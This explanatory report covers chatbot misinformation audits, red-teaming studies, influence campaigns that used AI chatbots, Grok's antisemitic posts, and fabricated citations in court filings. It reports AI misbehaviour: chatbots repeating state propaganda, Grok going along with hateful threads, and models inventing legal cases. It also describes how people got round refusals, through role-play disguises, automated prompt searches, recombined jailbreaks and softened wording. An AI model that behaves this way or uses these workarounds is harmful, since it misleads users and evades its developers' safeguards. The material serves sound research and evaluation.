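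A claim's subject mattered at least as much as the language. Claims about Taiwan produced false answers 33% of the time in English and 38% in Mandarin, while claims about the West produced 15% and 25%. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets report Taiwanese local news, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source. Alyukov and colleagues gave the same explanation for Pravda, but it has better support here because it fits the differences between topics as well as those between languages.

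Results for single chatbots are less reliable. Meta's chatbot gave false answers 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin, but with only 20 answers in each language, that is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English than in Mandarin. In July 2025, Le Chat gave false answers 40% of the time in French and 58% in English, but the following April it did slightly worse in French. The two audits used different claims, which alone may explain the change.

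The July 2026 audit also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among the models it tested, although the health audit by Modi and colleagues had already used Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. Either NewsGuard tested old models or its list was out of date, and the scores for those two chatbots are hard to interpret without knowing which.

### NPR's comparison with search engines

A chatbot's rate of false answers does little to show whether people should avoid chatbots, since they would otherwise get their news somewhere else. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test that compared chatbots with search engines. In mid-July 2026 they wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots, all with web access. NPR collected the results from four search engines and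 judged all the responses against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the false narrative roughly three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot challenged the question.

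NPR concluded that chatbots did surprisingly well, while NewsGuard treats similar results as alarming. In its Mandarin audit, published the same month, NewsGuard found false answers to 24% of neutral and leading questions in English. A quarter of the answers in NPR's test did not debunk the false claim, but some of those were muddled rather than false, so the chatbots NPR tested probably did somewhat better. NPR's verdict is more favourable mainly because NPR left out malign requests and had something to compare the chatbots with.

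For that comparison, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page uncritically repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this measure. The AI summaries that some search engines display above their links failed more often, although they also debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries did best and Microsoft Bing's did worst.

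This is decent evidence that chatbots are no worse than ordinary search for questions of this kind. The rule favored search engines, since a results page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass, even though a user might click a false one. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate for search because the test included Russian propaganda.

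The rule was also lenient toward chatbots that mention their doubts only late in an answer. Meta AI falsely claimed that the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, and many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

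NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. In a working paper, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found that AI tools in general are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer. He says the second answer is usually better, though NPR's test did not measure this.

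### How much 30 answers can show

NewsGuard normally publishes only an average for all chatbots because it considers the problem industry-wide, but it published results for individual chatbots for August 2025. The Decoder gives percentages for eight of the ten chatbots, which the table converts into counts out of 30. The 95% confidence intervals treat the answers as independent.

| Chatbot | False answers | Rate | 95% interval |
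|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection's Pi | 17 of 30 | 57% | 39% to 73% |
| Perplexity | 14 of 30 | 47% | 30% to 64% |
| ChatGPT, Meta AI | 12 of 30 each | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Copilot, Le Chat | 11 of 30 each | 37% | 22% to 54% |
| Gemini | 5 of 30 | 17% | 7% to 34% |
| Claude | 3 of 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |

Claude's lead over ChatGPT is probably real, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Its lead over Gemini is two answers and could easily be luck. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, but that is three more false answers and could also easily be luck. As in the health audits, the intervals understate the uncertainty, because the 30 prompts cover only ten claims.

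The average for all chatbots is based on a much larger sample, but it weights Pi and ChatGPT equally. ChatGPT has far more users, so the average is not the rate that a typical user would experience.

The test also includes only false claims, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. A chatbot that dismissed all surprising news as a hoax would get a perfect score, even though it would also dismiss surprising news that was true. Adding some true claims that sound unlikely would show whether a chatbot can distinguish them from false ones.

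NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results of its audits. It sells data on news sources and false claims that AI developers can use to train models and build safeguards, and its reports often recommend better sources as the remedy. Its May 2025 audit did not name the chatbots publicly, but NewsGuard offered the names to people who work at AI companies, which are potential customers. Its database of claims is proprietary, though it gives prompts and newer false claims to researchers who ask for them to run tests.

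None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and some outside evidence supports them. NPR says Wack has audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates. Euronews (2026) reported a separate study in which four versions of Mistral's models all scored below 40% at detecting Kremlin narratives. Most of the companies have not answered NewsGuard's criticisms in detail. None of the ten companies replied about the August 2025 audit, though in July 2026 Mistral said its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones.

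### Google's objection and real voters' questions

Google told NPR that the test queries were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the responses NPR had marked as failures gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo, another search engine in the test, made a similar criticism.

Google is surely right that few people ask about any one of these 15 narratives. NPR's result is the failure rate when people do ask, so it doesn't apply to all of Google's traffic. But NewsGuard picks claims because they are already spreading, and a false story can matter a great deal for a few days to people who have just seen it.

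A study of ordinary election questions gives some idea of how often chatbots make errors in more normal use. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real questions from voters to seven AI products. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Both figures are well below NewsGuard's rates.

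Chatbots also made mistakes on ordinary questions, and 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. When a tester asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on such an answer could miss the chance to register. Another study, by the start-up Forum AI, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions. AFP didn't report how Forum AI defined an error, but a count that includes every small slip will be higher than one that includes only clear errors.

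Claude repeated the fewest false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, but in the voter study it gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three answers on voting, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that the researchers had used an API for part of the study, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the public website and got similar results. The two audits used different versions of Claude and also tested different abilities. Rejecting a hoax requires a chatbot to discount unreliable information it finds online, while giving the right deadline requires it to find the current official page and copy the date correctly.

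## Red teaming: how much skill and time it takes

In most of the tests above, the testers chose their prompts in advance. A red teamer who gets a refusal tries something else. Two chatbots might both refuse every prompt on a fixed list, yet one might comply after ten minutes of rewording and the other only after a day. They would get the same score on the fixed test, but a red team would find the difference because its results include the effort the testers needed.

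The effort red teaming takes depends on the tester as well as the system. A report that a red team "broke" a chatbot is hard to interpret without knowing who tried, for how long and with what tools.

### Nearly 39,000 attempts by crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make a chatbot say something harmful in short conversations. The workers chose their own topics. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to find a failure.

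The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them as successful. Other raters might have given a different figure, since reviewers who read 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attempts had worked.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some testers were much more effective than others. The researchers could not tell whether this was related to the testers' backgrounds, because they had collected the data anonymously. The choice of subject seems to have mattered, since requests for advice on violence succeeded more often than attempts to get offensive language. Among the five most common subjects, testers did relatively well with non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, perhaps because those requests were subtler. Making many attempts was not a sign of skill, as some testers reused one template for requesting insults and changed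 only a word or two. This was a quick way to earn money, because testers were paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations.

The testers did not know which of several versions of the chatbot they were attacking. One version began every conversation with a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This prompt had made models less toxic in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used the fixed prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, but it made no discernible difference against the red team. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation, in which case the earlier tests made the safeguard look stronger than it was.

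The hardest version to attack used best-of-n sampling, which generated 16 drafts of each reply and showed the tester only the two least harmful. This result is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, under which extra drafts add very little protection, because the theorem is about the most effective prompt that exists and the crowdworkers had only a few turns to find one. This version was safe partly because it tended to give evasive answers.

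Training on human feedback also made models harder to attack, especially larger ones. By an automated measure of harm, the largest model trained this way was about as hard to attack as the best-of-n version. Both still produced many harmful replies.

The crowdworkers also missed an important weakness, so even their 38,961 attempts can't rule out failures that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's own staff found informally that the model trained on human feedback would write offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. Such attacks do not appear in the dataset, although the health auditors later used role-play as a standard disguise. The researchers also found no attempts to get harmful computer code, even though the models had trained partly on code.

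### Programs that search for bad outputs

Human red teaming is slow and expensive, so researchers have also trained programs to do it. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) first collect a varied sample of a model's outputs. They then label the sample and train a classifier on the labels. Finally, they train a second language model to write prompts, rewarding it when the classifier labels the first model's response as harmful.

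They first tried this on GPT-2-xl, a small early model, using an existing toxicity classifier instead of human labellers. The classifier rated under 1% of the model's unprompted sentences as toxic, compared with an average of 31% of its responses to the new prompts. The researchers counted text as toxic if the classifier gave it at least a 10% probability of being toxic, so the 31% cannot be compared with results from RealToxicityPrompts, where the cutoff is a score of 0.5. The program needed an extra reward for writing varied prompts. Without it, the prompts were almost entirely the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text.

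Their second target was false statements by a version of GPT-3. Contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements by whether a typical person would know them to be true or false. They labelled about 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. The program, guided by a classifier trained on these labels, wrote prompts about American politics, and some of the answers mentioned common subjects of misinformation.

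Casper and colleagues then repeated the search with a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. The program learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labelled as false. A search program will exploit the classifier's errors as readily as the target model's, so a high success rate from an automated red team may only show that the classifier is inaccurate.

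Developers who already have a good classifier can use it to filter the model's answers, so they have less need for a red team. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that red teaming is most valuable for failures that nobody has defined yet. It is also useful for finding what a filter misses, which is much of what specialists now do.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, try to defeat the safeguards of leading AI systems. In the Institute's first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they report finding a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The overview appeared on 18 December 2025 and covers two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

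Finding a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The Institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and attributes it to extra layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs.

These two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. The second system required a new attack. The improvement still matters, because closing known weaknesses stops people who can copy an attack but not invent one. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

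Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and the Institute stresses that progress has been uneven:

- Some recent systems gave in to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.
- Safeguards were much stronger for biological misuse than for most other subjects. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.
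- Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break, according to Davies. Their developers also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

For abuse and disinformation, the 10-minute figure is probably more relevant. Some filters cover only one subject, and subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block. A developer can refuse most detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without inconveniencing many people, but a chatbot that refused to discuss vaccines would be much less useful. In the health audits, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI often wrote disinformation when asked directly, so users often needed less than 10 minutes.

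The Institute also warns that its comparison of the two systems measures only how often a model complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them. This limit is important in biology, where wrong instructions may be useless. It matters much less for disinformation and insults, because an article doesn't have to be accurate to mislead someone, and using an insult requires no expertise.

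To test whether more capable models are better at recognising attacks, the Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which is good evidence that capability alone does not protect a model. The Institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their safeguards. The comparison did not measure effort, so that conclusion relies on what the testers learned from working with the companies.

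### Results from 2026

In 2026 the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for its safeguards against malicious hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour result does not show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because the earlier test was about biology, not hacking.

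A count of expert hours also leaves out the work computers do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which an unnamed system refused a dangerous request. The red team then used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the system complied. Such a tool lets an expert do much more in an hour.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers split known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software to recombine them. They then sent four models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other dangers. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

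| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated at over $14,000 |

The ranking is more reliable than the prices. FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has its software, which would cost far more than $58 to build. But it also assumes the attacker makes little effort, and it found that expertise could increase the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Errors by the automated judge also affect the prices. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that the judge had missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the true cost of breaking Gemini may be even lower than the price in the table.

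The $14,000 estimate is for searching with this particular software. A specialist may find a quicker way, so an attacker might spend less. At $500 an hour, the Institute's six hours on GPT-5.5 would have cost $3,000, not counting computing. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and may be harder to break, but the high cost of automated search is a poor guide to what a skilled person's work would cost.

Developers run their own automated searches for jailbreaks. OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time looking for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running 80 chips for a year. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

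That is a large improvement, and Astra's separate filters may catch some of the remaining attacks. But the company reported this result on its own test, and a refusal rate does not measure how long a person would need to find an attack that works. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a tester learns from each refusal and a developer may block an account after several suspicious requests.

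### From an attacker's effort to a user's risk

These results do not show how often ordinary users encounter harmful output, because none of them includes conversations in which nobody tried to cause harm. The 35% success rate in Ganguli and colleagues' exercise is a share of attempts by people Anthropic paid to cause a failure. The Institute's finding is a share of systems, and FAR.AI's is a price.

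Estimating a user's risk from a red-team success rate requires knowing what share of conversations are attacks. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attempt to get abuse and 35% of those attempts succeeded, about 1 conversation in 2,900 would contain abuse that a user had deliberately obtained. With the same success rate but only 1 attempt in 100,000 conversations, the figure would be about 1 in 290,000.

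Even the correct figure would leave out harmful answers, such as an invented drug dose, given to innocent questions. A successful attack would also count as one event whether the user deleted the result or posted it a thousand times. To measure how often users encounter harmful output, researchers have to sample real conversations.

Red teaming can show who is able to cause a failure. Even a casual attacker can afford an attack that costs $24, but until somebody publishes it, most people can't carry out an attack that takes a specialist seven hours.

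### What testers are told to look for

The crowdworkers who never asked for harmful code had received very open instructions, and more specific ones might have led some of them to try. To find out how much instructions matter, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, subject, examples and the definition of harm. Some were a single line and others ran to more than 500 words. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

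They then ran an experiment with language models as the red teamers. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Ganguli and colleagues', and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the attacking model wrote 100 prompts, and a program refined them against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

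Instructions that named either only a broad kind of harm, such as "physical harm", or one precise harm led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, while those that defined harm explicitly had lower ones. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

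The evidence about the level of detail is stronger than that about examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues controlled the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts. A text that defines harm may differ from the others in many ways, and five texts are too few to separate the effects of those differences. In addition, the attackers were language models, and people may react differently to the same instructions. For example, a definition might help a person who is unsure what counts as harmful.

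Still, the study gives good reason to distrust comparisons between red-team exercises with unpublished instructions. Two teams could attack the same chatbot and report different success rates only because one team's instructions included examples.

Choosing what to test begins before anyone writes instructions. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of red-team prompts. They found that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook who is using a chatbot, where, and in what kind of interaction. A blunt answer about dieting might be fine for most adults but dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder, and a test that scores single answers without considering the user would miss the difference.

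Some practitioners write new prompts, while others reuse existing collections. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list four widely used collections, including Anthropic's crowdworker conversations. A team that relies on those conversations also misses the attacks they lack, such as role-play attacks.

### When the testers are the targets

One way to find harms that developers overlook is to recruit the people those harms affect. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. A common stereotype is that people from these universities are inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. After a 20-minute introduction, each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a public chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce that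 stereotype.

They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful, or about one success for every 17 minutes of testing. The researchers had not chosen them for technical skill. Their prompts averaged 17 words, and their conversations averaged almost seven turns. Role-play was the most common approach and worked in 26 of 37 attempts.

Many participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. They also drew on their own lives. One former private tutor based a scenario on how parents in competitive neighbourhoods talk about tutors from regional universities. Participants who were better at detecting bias tended to have more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. With only 20 people, the true correlation could be between about 0.06 and 0.77, but the result suggests that experience of a stereotype helps in this kind of testing.

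The work also upset the participants. Their distress and negative emotions rose between the start and end of the task, with large effect sizes of about 1. They became more conscious of the stigma against them. Their regard for their own group fell, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.049), and their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of reactions that included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

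Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, found that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. The crowdworkers could choose subjects they were comfortable with, while the Korean participants had to spend the whole session on insults to people like themselves. That probably explains much of the difference, but Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders who did the same task. They also measured the effects only right after the session, so they could not tell how long they lasted.

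The participants had more protection than most testers are likely to get. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, monitored distress during the session, and let people stop at any time with full pay. Afterwards, the researchers offered a breathing exercise, a debriefing and contact details for free counselling. Red teaming without such precautions could do more harm.

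Most participants nevertheless wanted to continue, and 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Many felt they were protecting other people from biased systems, which gave them a sense of purpose. But those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (correlation −0.58), so organisers can't assume that the most committed testers are coping best.

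## Harmful and unreliable outputs in real use

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people testing a chatbot. Cases from real use also show what happened to the text afterwards, including who published it and who noticed the problem. Some involve users who deliberately asked for misleading text, and others involve professionals who wanted accurate text but passed on a model's mistakes.

### Influence campaigns

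OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on users they have banned for misuse. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The total includes networks running scams, hacking operations and influence campaigns, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns that used Claude. Anthropic rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread. The table follows Anthropic's account of who ran each campaign.

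| Campaign | What it produced with Claude's help | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| French advertising agency, paid by clients | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish company, Malaysian politics | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, and a fake news site | Two |
| Iranian opposition group | Messages in the name of a real activist | Two |
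| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans and propaganda in several languages | Three |
| Supporter of a Bangladeshi party | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Three |
| UAE officials, against the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports, and testimony for a UN session | Three |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts and articles | Four |
| Russian state media | Articles and on-screen text for broadcasts | None given |

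Most of the content drew little or no response from real people. The French agency's articles appeared in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but they seem to have attracted few real readers. The campaigns that reached the most people already had an outlet, such as a radio station or a state broadcaster.

A campaign can reach a high category without a large audience. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), two campaigns reached the low end of Category Four because news sites in Argentina and several African countries had published their articles. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Many of the African articles were credited to a Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research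 database, which editors could also have checked before publishing.

In a Russian campaign described in the same report, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether a model wrote the text. The tweets weren't identical, so wording may explain part of the 2,600-fold difference in views, but probably not most of it.

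The health audits left open whether a shortage of text limits disinformation. These campaigns suggest that it usually doesn't, since most had plenty of text but too few readers. Models still saved them a lot of work. One person ran the Bangladeshi campaign with 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested fake stories in fixed batches.

An earlier campaign had more contact with the public. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that a commercial operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 ran over 100 fake accounts, which engaged with tens of thousands of real users. That figure doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

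### What refusals and output checks missed

In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal. OpenAI found matching posts online, which did not seem to come from its models and attracted very little attention. The user also described running Chinese open-weight models locally, where no developer can monitor or ban users.

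Some of Claude's refusals changed what a campaign produced. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The Malaysian operation softened its wording after refusals and continued. Neither workaround needed the hours of expert effort that the UK AI Security Institute spent on its hardest targets.

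Many of the texts would also pass an output audit that checked each one separately. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts from China that posed as Americans, complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories. A real American could have written the same comments. The deception was about who was posting, so detecting it requires information about the accounts as well as the text. OpenAI put this campaign in Category One.

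The model's text can also be a small part of the deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a dubious think tank with a website full of academic articles. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Most of those posts got few views, though the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

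The developers' reports are good evidence that such campaigns exist and decent evidence about the reach of the ones they describe, but poor evidence about campaigns in general. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it banned several operators before they could build an audience, which partly explains the low reach. Developers also choose which cases to publish and have an obvious interest in those they caught early. They can't see most of what happens after text leaves their platforms, and their reports would not include a campaign that succeeded without anyone noticing.

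### Grok's standing instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the social network where it replies to users. NPR and other news organisations reported that it had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Because the replies were public, many people who had never written a prompt saw them.

xAI apologised on 12 July and published an explanation. It blamed an update to the code around the chatbot, which had been active for about 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. The update had brought back old standing instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, they made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, even when those posts contained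 hate speech.

The explanation fits DecodingTrust, which found that changing the standing instructions was enough to make GPT-3.5 toxic even on harmless prompts. But those instructions were written to produce toxic text, while xAI's were apparently meant to make Grok more entertaining. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation sounds harmless, but it can lead a model to produce hateful text when the conversation is hateful.

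Users share some of the responsibility, since some had clearly tried to provoke Grok. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. But only xAI could have tested the instructions before they went live. It identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions after the posts had appeared. Running the new version on a few dozen hateful threads beforehand would probably have revealed the problem. xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it because they can't repeat the experiments on the system as it was that day.

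### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments. A chatbot can invent a decision with a realistic name, court and date, and a reader can't tell it is fake without looking it up.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The total has grown quickly:

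| Date | Cases | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 | MPR News (2025) |
| March 2026 | 1,174 | Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill, a legal data company |

The latest total includes 1,492 cases from the United States. Vaquill counted 885 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers led to a professional sanction.

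The rise doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless with AI, because more lawyers may be using chatbots, more judges may be looking for fake citations, and more people may be sending cases to Charlotin. The database also doesn't count filings in which someone used AI and made no mistake. Its total is a minimum, and the true number is almost certainly much higher. Reason's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online.

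Several checks failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of America's most prestigious law firms. In April 2026 the firm was representing people appointed by British Virgin Islands authorities to oversee assets of the Prince Group. It filed a motion in a New York bankruptcy court that, according to Legal Cheek (2026), misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed other legal sources and cited a case that did not exist. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, spotted errors and told the court.

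Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter dated 18 April for hallucinated material in a motion. He wrote that the firm had policies and training meant to prevent such errors, but that the people preparing the motion had not followed the policies, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. A separate review of the citations then missed the errors. Futurium's commentary *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach* counts 42 errors in the list attached to the letter. The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that the firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more hallucinations.

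The lawyers who signed the motion were responsible for checking it, and the firm had the staff and databases to do so. Searching for a case by name is enough to reveal that it doesn't exist, so it is unlikely that anyone searched. The firm's review did not include opening every source. The other side had a much stronger incentive to open them all, because each error it found weakened its opponent.

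### Other ways a legal check can fail

Opposing lawyers don't always check each other's citations. The Los Angeles Times describes a dispute between former partners in California over custody of a Labrador called Kyra. One lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm didn't notice and cited the same cases, including in a draft order that a judge then signed. The lawyers on both sides and the judge could have looked up the cases, but each may have assumed that someone else had.

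In a Louisiana case, a law clerk checked the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude and found fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's discovery should have led the lawyer to distrust both the rest of the draft and Claude's corrections.

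Checking can also happen too early. Two partners at a Maryland firm told a court that they had researched their cases in Westlaw, an established legal database, and then used an AI tool to edit the briefs. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) reports that, by their account, the tool introduced inaccurate quotations. If so, they had verified an earlier version of the text they filed. The firm has stopped using the tool on documents with case citations.

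### Reports from the large accounting firms

In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with fabricated references and quotations, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. The report cost about A$440,000 and examined a system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. Deloitte should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the employment department could have checked them before putting it online. Instead, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. One clue was a book he had never heard of, supposedly written by a colleague. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI, and maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

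Knowing the field helped Rudge, but anyone could have searched a library catalogue and seen that the book was missing. The problem would remain even if the conclusion were correct, because a government that pays for evidence needs to know which evidence supports the conclusion.

Three more firms had similar trouble in 2026, after GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined their publications:

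- EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in loyalty schemes. GPTZero said that more than 70% of its 27 citations were invented or wrong, including one to a McKinsey report that did not exist. The report was marketing material and not work for a client, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.
- KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents from October 2025. GPTZero found that only 5 of its 45 citations correctly pointed to the source they named. UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said that the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, as The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports.
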